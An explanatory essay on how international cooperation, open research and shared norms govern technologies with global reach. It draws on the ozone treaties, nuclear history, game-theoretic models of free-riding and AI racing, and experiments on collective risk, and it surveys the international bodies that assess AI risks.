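# International cooperation, open research and shared norms as tools for governing technologies with global impact

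## What international cooperation, open research and shared norms can do

Governments, scientists and companies use international cooperation, open research and shared norms to govern technologies that affect people far outside the country that develops them. These tools have a very uneven record. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, countries have phased out 99 per cent of those substances, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. In 1946, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control atomic energy, under what became known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes it as "a dead letter by early 1947". In the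 arms race that followed, the nuclear powers built well over 50,000 weapons.

### Why national law is not enough

Some harms cross borders regardless of national law. Air currents carry ozone-destroying gases into the stratosphere from wherever people release them, and the worst loss occurs over Antarctica, where there is no industry to regulate. No country could have protected the ozone layer above it by regulating only its own factories. AI's harms can also cross borders, through the internet. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes how a company can develop a system in one country, someone in a second can misuse it, and the damage can fall on a third, or on several at once if the misuse is a cyberattack. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) doubt that a state can manage the risks even at home by regulating on its own, because its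 citizens can use foreign products and be harmed by accidents abroad.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a government that holds back its own developers may lose ground, commercially or militarily, to rivals that do not. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical value of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it adequately, and they note that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness in 2023. Inconsistent national rules can cause a milder problem, unrelated to rivalry. Developers may decline to export to some countries, and people there go without the benefits.

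Knowledge is hard to control because it spreads. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War at the end of the Second World War, argued that facts about the atom belong to nature, that nobody could hide them, and that trying to would only push the Soviet Union to build a bomb in secret. Summerscales (2026) adds in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, that the Soviet Union was already doing so with the help of spies at Los Alamos. American planners in 1946 therefore planned to control uranium, since no country could make a bomb without it and they thought it was rare. By the 1950s it was clear that uranium ore was fairly abundant, so controlling the mines was no longer workable.

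The nearest thing to uranium in AI is compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. A small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain behind it, so compute is easier to monitor than ideas. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate holds, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1 million to match in four years. Controlling compute can therefore delay the spread of a given ability, but probably not for long.

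### What each tool changes

International cooperation changes what states have agreed to do. An agreement is binding if states accept it as an obligation under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. It is non-binding if they make only a political promise, as the G7 countries did in 2023 with their Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Many treaties are binding but provide no means of enforcement. Non-binding agreements are also becoming more common. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) points to a shift in US policy from treaties towards such agreements.

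A single agreement is seldom enough to govern an international issue. Scholars use the word regime for the rules, bodies and habits that together govern one. The ozone regime, for example, includes a convention under which countries share their research and observations, the later Montreal Protocol with its five amendments, and a fund that helps developing countries comply.

Open research is the practice of making findings, methods, data or tools available to everyone, which spreads both knowledge and capabilities. It can support an agreement directly. When scientists publish their measurements of the ozone layer, a government that distrusts its neighbours can check for itself whether the layer is recovering. But openness can cause problems with dual-use technology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium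 for a bomb. From 1953 the United States offered other countries nuclear know-how in return for a promise not to build weapons, and Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the recipients that built them anyway.

The most consequential thing an AI developer can publish is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Releasing weights goes well beyond publishing a method, because people who download them get a trained model, while readers of a paper still need to find the compute and skill to use the method.

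A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, backed by approval and disapproval, though not necessarily by law. Norms change what people consider acceptable. The standard example is poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let states own them and had no enforcement mechanism. The major powers still largely refrained from using them in the Second World War, and Summerscales gives much of the credit to the stigma. The written rule alone cannot explain this restraint, because states had largely disregarded the 1899 Hague ban on gas projectiles. The difference by the Second World War was the experience of chlorine in the trenches. But the powers also feared retaliation in kind, and it is hard to say how much of their restraint came from stigma.

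These tools can interfere with one another. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to advanced AI as a reward for states that join a safety regime, but this gives states little reason to join if developers have already made the same technology available to everyone.

### AI in December 2026

Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

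At the end of 2026 the leading frontier developers are American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models that the public can use, while the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before its release in November, the company's newest model settled two unsolved questions about black holes, produced working designs for three electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic offers this model to all users as Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only to authorised organisations as Mythos, which lacks those safeguards. National governments have some control over companies at home. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that Anthropic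 had to pull earlier models of both names because of government directives. But an international agreement that covered only products on the market would miss the most capable systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that many of their employees believe the strongest cannot be released safely.

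### The institutions that scholars have proposed

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for an international AI body and sorted them by function into seven models. Ho and colleagues instead began by listing eight functions that might need to be performed internationally, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips. They found that existing bodies performed only a few of these, and grouped the eight into four hypothetical organisations. The two schemes are fairly compatible.

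| Model in Maas and Villalobos | What such a body does | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | An existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know about an issue | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Brings governments closer to a common response | No separate body | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development |
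| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states apply them | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as standard-setter | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors, inspects and restricts dangerous activity | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as monitor | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the response | No separate body | Financial Stability Board |
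| International joint research | Pools money, equipment and scientists | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Brings a technology to those who lack it | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

Maas and Villalobos found that proposals for enforcement bodies were especially common, many of them variations on an "IAEA for AI", but that rather few proposals dealt with emergency response. They also note that creating an institution is only one option. A state can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports. Governments can also apply existing international law or extend the work of existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos warn that advocates of new bodies, especially those who cite organisations founded decades ago as precedents, often underestimate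 how strongly states now prefer these easier options.

Microsoft similarly concluded, after consulting experts on several of the bodies in the table, that asking which functions AI needs is more useful than asking which institution AI governance should imitate. Microsoft is not neutral, since any such body would regulate it, but the examples in Maas and Villalobos support its conclusion. Their paper lists the IAEA under regulation and enforcement, under early warning (through a convention on nuclear accidents) and under access (through its bank of nuclear fuel). People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may therefore have quite different institutions in mind.

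### Four questions for judging an arrangement

Maas and Villalobos catalogue designs but acknowledge that they did not always assess which ones work. Judging an arrangement requires asking who takes part, who complies, whether the outcome changes, and whether it works fast enough.

The ozone treaties have 198 parties and universal ratification. But a high number of parties can be misleading if the few states able to cause the harm stay out. For AI, Ho and colleagues think it may be important to cover all countries, and above all those whose companies are at the frontier. They see a dilemma in starting with a club of like-minded states, which can decide more easily but may then find it harder to enlist the others. States can also adopt standards without joining the body that sets them. Many states outside the Financial Action Task Force, for example, adopt its standards against money laundering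 because they consider it in their own interest.

A state can meet its obligations under an agreement while the harm continues. The Montreal Protocol's limits, for example, do not apply to ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals, so these gases can leak even if every party complies fully. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced for this use would escape into the air and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report emissions in sharp contrast to that assumption. High compliance can also mean that an agreement requires little beyond what states would have done anyway.

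Judging whether an agreement changed the outcome requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, because raw figures can make a successful agreement look like a failure. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average extent of about 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, a ring of winds around Antarctica that traps cold air. The hole could have been another one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been as plentiful as at their peak in 2000. Atmospheric scientists can estimate this because they understand the chemistry. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI would develop without a given agreement, so claims that an AI agreement has succeeded or failed will be much harder to test.

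How quickly international cooperation must work depends on the technology. People consider the Montreal Protocol a success, even though UNEP expects ozone over the Antarctic to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty. The IAEA also developed slowly. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first document on safeguards (the accounting, monitoring and inspections used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use) in 1961. It took on a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos doubt that AI allows time for such slow development. Ho and colleagues observed that by 2023, models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggest that an international body might work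 with faster-moving groups of experts, and that a few frontier states might have to deal with the most urgent risks first, although this would include a narrower range of views than a broader membership would.

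## Identifying the cooperation problem and the precedents that share it

Anyone designing an international arrangement needs to know what stops states from acting well without one, because inspectors add little when states only need to agree on a standard to solve the problem themselves, and a standard achieves little when every state gains by ignoring it.

Often the obstacle is free-riding, where a state benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. States are tempted to do this when they bear the whole burden of their own restraint but receive only part of the benefit, as with greenhouse gas emissions or fishing on the high seas. In other cases states lack only a common standard. Separate computer networks could not exchange data until their builders adopted the same protocols, and once most had done so, nobody gained by using different ones. In some cases everyone's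 safety depends on the least careful actor. No country could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox while the disease was still spreading in another. A technology can also set off a race, in which the first to finish wins a large prize and taking care slows competitors down.

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett uses a similar classification, which also includes goods that one state or a small group can supply for everyone, such as asteroid deflection.

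To identify the cooperation problem, it helps to ask whether a state would restrain itself if it were certain that every other state would. If it would not, the problem is free-riding. If it would, states lack either an agreement on what to do or confidence that others will do it. In a race, it also matters how much worse it is to come second than first.

### A game with ten states

Suppose ten states are deciding whether to hold back a dangerous technology. A state that holds back gives up 4 and provides every state, itself included, with a benefit of 1. If it holds back alone, it therefore loses 3. If all ten hold back, each receives 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6. But a state that doesn't hold back while the other nine do receives 9 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 3 if it doesn't hold back. So without an agreement no state does, and each ends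 up with 0 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. It arises whenever a state that holds back gives up more than it gains from doing so itself, but less than all states gain together.

Now suppose that each state still loses 4 by restraining, but gains 10 if all ten restrain and nothing otherwise. A state that is certain that the other nine will restrain now comes out 6 ahead by restraining and gains nothing by refusing, so it has no reason to cheat. Its worry is that another state will fail to restrain, leaving it with a loss of 4. If it believes that each of the others will restrain with probability p, independently of the rest, its expected gain from restraint is 10 × p^9, which exceeds 4 only when p is a little over 90 per cent or higher. At 80 per cent, the chance that all nine restrain is only 13 per cent, and the expected gain is 1.3, less than the 4 it would lose.

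This all-or-nothing game is a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do. Universal restraint is stable, but so is universal refusal. A state needs at least a 40 per cent chance that all the others will show restraint. If there are thirty states and they decide independently, each must be about 97 per cent sure of every other state, compared with 40 per cent if there are only two. The requirement is less strict if states tend to move together.

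In the all-or-nothing game, anything that makes states more confident in one another helps, including inspections. But confidence alone does not help in the free-riding game, because a state that is sure the others will cooperate still gains 3 by cheating.

### Why treaties have to enforce themselves

Within a country, people caught in a prisoners' dilemma can sign a contract and let the courts enforce it. States have no such court. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that no state has to join a treaty and that nobody can reliably force a state that has joined to comply. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by staying in and complying than by leaving, given how the others would react.

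Economists look for a stable coalition, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes how such a coalition holds together. When a country leaves, the remaining members reduce their own efforts. This punishes the country that left but also harms the remaining members.

In the free-riding game, an agreement can achieve little. If states restrain only when they gain by it, the agreement needs at least five members, because four would only break even. With five, each member gains 1. If one left, the other four would stop restraining and the leaver's gain would fall to 0, so it stays. An outsider gains 5 from the members' restraint and would gain only 2 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement settles at five members and produces a total gain of 30 out of a possible 60. With a hundred states and the same costs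 and benefits, it would still settle at five members but produce only 5 per cent of the possible gain.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similarly discouraging conclusion with two more elaborate models, one of them an indefinitely repeated game. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies the theory to actual treaties. Its best example of success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, which had only four parties: the United States, Russia, Japan, and Britain on behalf of Canada. The treaty banned hunting seals at sea, the most wasteful way to hunt them. Russia and the United States, which had the breeding grounds, gave the other two a share of their catch. If the parties could not settle a violation, any of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice.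 A country that cheated therefore risked losing its share and bringing back the unrestricted hunting that had nearly wiped out the seals.

The Montreal Protocol seems to contradict the theory, since it has nearly 200 parties and imposes heavy obligations. FAO suggests that it may have achieved little beyond what countries would have done anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's measures would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. By that estimate, the United States was hardly in a prisoners' dilemma. But the estimate covers one rich country that had already banned the chemicals in aerosols, and does not show that poorer countries would have acted alone. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives more credit to the treaty's design,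 because its restrictions on trade with non-members made joining worthwhile as long as others joined.

Barrett (2016) argues in *The Paris Agreement* that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, so negotiators should try to turn enforcement problems into coordination problems. Technical standards sometimes allow this. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the MARPOL treaty, which reduced oil releases from tankers through a standard that became more valuable to each country as more countries adopted it.

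In war, the threat of retaliation can make an agreement self-enforcing. In an extract from his 2018 book *Army of None*, included in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre argues that this threat deters violations and that the treaty mainly gives states a clear line to coordinate on. During the Second World War, Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, but not against enemies who could retaliate with them. This suggests that states held back from using poison gas more from fear of retaliation than because of stigma.

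### When the prize goes to the first

In a race, an actor that takes care risks letting a less careful rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for AI as a competition between several teams to build the first powerful system. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

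A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The race depends mostly on skill when µ is large and mostly on cutting corners when µ is small. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More rivals raise the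 danger because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

When every team knows every capability, the leader considers only the team just behind it. If the leader is too careful, that team can gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. The highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

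With µ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more knowledge generally raise the danger in this model, but not always. When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. When both µ and e are low, two teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than two that know only their own, though the risk is still lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's.

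These results rest on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish takes everything, only the winner's safety matters, care always slows a team down, and the teams cannot make agreements. AI developers have so far released one model after another with no obvious finish line, and a company that falls behind can catch up. The race model fits better if developers believe some future system will give its owner a decisive lead, because they will then race for it whether or not they are right.

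The finding about knowledge also applies only to what teams learn about their rivals' capabilities. The model includes no promises about safety, so it doesn't test the effect of learning whether rivals have kept them. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about publicising who is ahead, but not an argument against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust needed for an agreement.

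*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race. In that model, investing in safety can increase total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### What groups do in the laboratory

Economists can test whether people respond to such incentives as the theory predicts. Milinski and colleagues ran an experiment in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and repeats its design. Players in groups of six received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which had to reach €120. If it fell short, each player lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment. Most groups missed the target, and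 only about half reached it even when the probability of loss was 90 per cent.

A player who gave a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. It was therefore sensible for groups to fail at the lowest risk, but the failures at 90 per cent need explaining.

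Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. The players bought chips for a common pool. Each could buy ten at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid every player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player suffered a loss. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

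| What players knew | Loss to each player | Chips needed | Average chips given by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | €10 to €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In the last two treatments, 16 of the 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four still faced a risk of at least 80 per cent, and all four suffered the loss. Cooperation broke down when groups were uncertain about where the catastrophe would begin, but uncertainty about its size did not reduce cooperation.

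The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects fifteen chips from each of the others can pay €6 for the last fifteen and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, and only once the pool has reached 100. That chip is worth about €0.20 to its buyer, including its ordinary return, but about €2 to the whole group, which turns the coordination game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

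When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player fell far short. Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more on average, but most gave less than they had promised.

Later experiments refine the result. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fail once it passes a certain level, and the players in their experiment behaved as predicted. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises evidence that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. In the experiments behind *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective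 risks*, groups also did better when members could share how they felt and what they expected, although genuine free-riders ignored these messages.

Students with €31 each are poor proxies for governments, which differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, bargain for years, and can change the rules or pay one another. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how likely a real treaty is to work. The experiments are better evidence about causes. Students from the same university, with similar stakes, mostly kept their promises in some treatments and broke them in others, so a failure to cooperate need not come from bad character or a lack of concern. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries endorsed a limit of 2°C and then pledged too little to meet it. The Accord fits the pattern, but real countries also face much higher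 costs and sharper disputes over fairness than the students did.

### Testing a precedent

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asks which traits made each past arrangement work or fail. People often choose a precedent because the technology looks similar. Vermeer's comparison concerns traits more than incentives, so the last column below adds the cooperation problem that each history suggests.

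| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets | Main cooperation problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Race between great powers |
| Internet | No, at the outset | Falling over time | Yes | Common standard |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Least careful supplier |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Least careful laboratory |

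The internet succeeded with little government control. The US government paid for much of the early research, then handed the running of the network to private bodies, and engineers settled standards by circulating proposals openly. This worked because everyone gained from being compatible. Some organisations, including Mozilla, want the same openness for AI. Vermeer replies that they would need to show how openness deals with international competition and with rivals who do not share its norms.

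US export controls on encryption are a cautionary precedent. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined users abroad obtained it anyway, and American firms lost sales to foreign ones that faced no such limits. Products that used deliberately weak encryption to comply left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. In the terms of the ten-state game, the United States was restraining alone, and it bore these harms without keeping strong encryption from determined users abroad.

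Vermeer then matches precedents to three possible futures. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, the best guide is nuclear arrangements. If it poses little risk, the internet is a better guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, the most useful precedent is genetic engineering, where researchers built shared norms with help from trusted scientific bodies. But a single AI capability can move from the first future to the third as the compute it needs gets cheaper, so controls modelled on nuclear ones might still work for frontier capabilities but no longer for older ones.

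The comparison also depends on what it covers. Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as not dual-use, but only by describing policy as it stood around 1975 and excluding biological weapons. If biological weapons were included, genetic engineering would look considerably more like AI.

The nuclear comparison is the most popular and the most disputed. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about the risks. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond. Zaidi and Dafoe, in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, add an objection about races. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but nobody has identified a point at which more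 capable AI stops being worth having, so an AI race may have no natural stopping point.

Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear technology by arguing that most of its uses do not require the two to be closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry. It also provides warnings. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, so a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI may meet the same response. Finally, the analogy widens the range of proposals that people take seriously, because governments once openly discussed giving atomic technology to an international body.

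This defence is only partly convincing. The review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which favours writers who already found the comparison useful. Taking a bold proposal seriously is also no evidence that it would work. Even as a warning, a precedent must resemble the present case in some way. The fate of the Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if today's rivals have similar reasons for suspicion. But the similarity has to be in the parties' incentives, which can match even when the technologies are as different as a metal and software.

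Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology, like AI, had no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. States repeatedly disagreed over where to draw it, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

A useful test of a precedent therefore starts with the parties' incentives, meaning whether they wanted to free-ride, agree on a standard, be sure the others would cooperate, or win. The next questions are whether they had something they could count or control, how many of them had to agree, and whether the outcome would have happened anyway. The last question is usually the hardest to answer because, as Hatz notes, history provides no direct counterfactuals, and the nuclear age happened only once. Whether studying history improves AI policy is also untested. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory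 AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues ran a workshop that combined historical cases with scenarios of the future, and recommended designing later workshops to measure whether the history helped.

### Which parts of AI pose which problem

AI poses all of these problems at once, in different parts of its development. Training the most capable models is a race with few leading entrants, which makes an agreement easier to reach, as it did for the four parties to the fur seal treaty. But the best American and Chinese models are only months apart, and in the race model a narrow lead makes the leader careless.

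Costly safeguards on released models invite free-riding. A developer that delays a release or blocks some requests bears the expense and may lose customers, while people everywhere benefit if there are fewer cyberattacks. Free-riding is also a problem between states, because a government that requires such safeguards protects foreigners as well as its own citizens.

The spread of dangerous capabilities depends on the least careful actor. If ten developers can build a dangerous model and one publishes the weights, or lets someone steal them, the restraint of the other nine loses much of its value. It keeps some value because delay gives people time to strengthen their defences, so treating the problem as an all-or-nothing game somewhat overstates it. Still, each developer needs more confidence in the others as costs fall and more developers reach the same level.

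Testing models and reporting accidents mainly require a common standard. States may argue over whose to adopt, but once most have settled on one, the rest have little reason to differ. Research on making AI safe is closest to the asteroid case, because one laboratory could find a method that serves everyone. The laboratory would have to share the method, though, and Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that competitors might use the extra safety to move faster.

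The danger of losing control of AI resembles the laboratory games with an unknown threshold, since nobody knows at what level of capability it begins. If the experiments are a guide, fear of catastrophe will not be enough to make states hold back. Negotiators could choose a visible line, such as a limit on training compute. But Thomas Schelling, the strategist whom Scharre quotes on poison gas, thought the strongest limits are simple and not a matter of degree, and a compute limit is a matter of degree. Crossing it would also not automatically cause disaster, so states would need some other reason to respect it.

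## Establishing an agreed account of the risks

Governments that disagree about how dangerous a technology is will disagree about what to give up to control it. Cooperation also suffers when nobody knows where the danger begins, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. States therefore often ask scientists for an assessment, a review of existing research that sets out what experts know, how sure they are and where they disagree. It is hard to produce an assessment that scientists consider accurate and governments accept as a basis for negotiation.

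### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but an elected bureau chooses them and may pick people nobody nominated. The bureau must balance disciplines, scientific views, regions and gender.

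IPCC authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed literature, and must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review this draft for at least six weeks, then governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how the authors responded to a government's requests.

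Governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, again for at least eight weeks, and then meet to approve it line by line. They accept the much longer report behind it without negotiating its text. The summary matters more politically because its sentences and figures are the ones that reach ministers' speeches and the media, as *The Politics of Approval* explains.

Line-by-line approval lets governments weaken the wording. *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, a journalist's account in EcoWatch, reports that in 2023 Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear in the summary. But a government that has approved every line cannot easily dispute the findings when negotiations begin.

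Each IPCC assessment cycle takes years. The sixth ran from 2015 to March 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). The seventh should end in late 2029, according to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7* (2026). But Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an article on a meeting in March 2026, reports that countries had failed at five consecutive meetings to agree whether the main reports should come out before a review of climate progress that ends in 2028, in time to inform it, or afterwards.

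### The ozone panels

The expert panels on ozone are smaller and have a narrower task. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, with advice from panels of experts. Three panels now cover the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the harmful chemicals. Governments set the panels' terms of reference but do not negotiate their summaries line by line.

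The first panels reported in 1989. A year later, in London, the parties agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals completely, instead of halving them as planned, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. The panels reported on both the damage and the available substitutes to a meeting that had the power to change the limits. Their reports were only part of the reason for the stricter limits, since chemical companies were developing substitutes anyway, which made such limits easier to accept.

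### Three bodies for AI

Three international bodies now do parts of this work for AI, but none reports to a treaty meeting that could tighten limits on AI, because no such treaty exists.

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project.

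The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two of any nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as its co-chairs.

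The third body is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began work in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a later meeting in San Diego. The network concentrates on how to test AI and leaves general assessments of the risks to others. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance, which covers how to choose tests, get a model to show its full ability and make results comparable. Without common methods, two institutes could reach different conclusions about the same model only because one gave it more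 time or better tools.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review evidence on general-purpose AI | Review evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Improve the science of testing AI |
| Members | Over 100 experts; 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominate an adviser | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | Institutes of nine countries and the EU |
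| Support | The UK government provides the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with UN staff | Each government funds its own institute |
| Output | Annual report | Annual report and shorter thematic briefs | Shared guidance and research |
| Limits | Does not recommend policies | Cannot prescribe policy, set rules or cover military AI | Cannot bind its members or AI companies |

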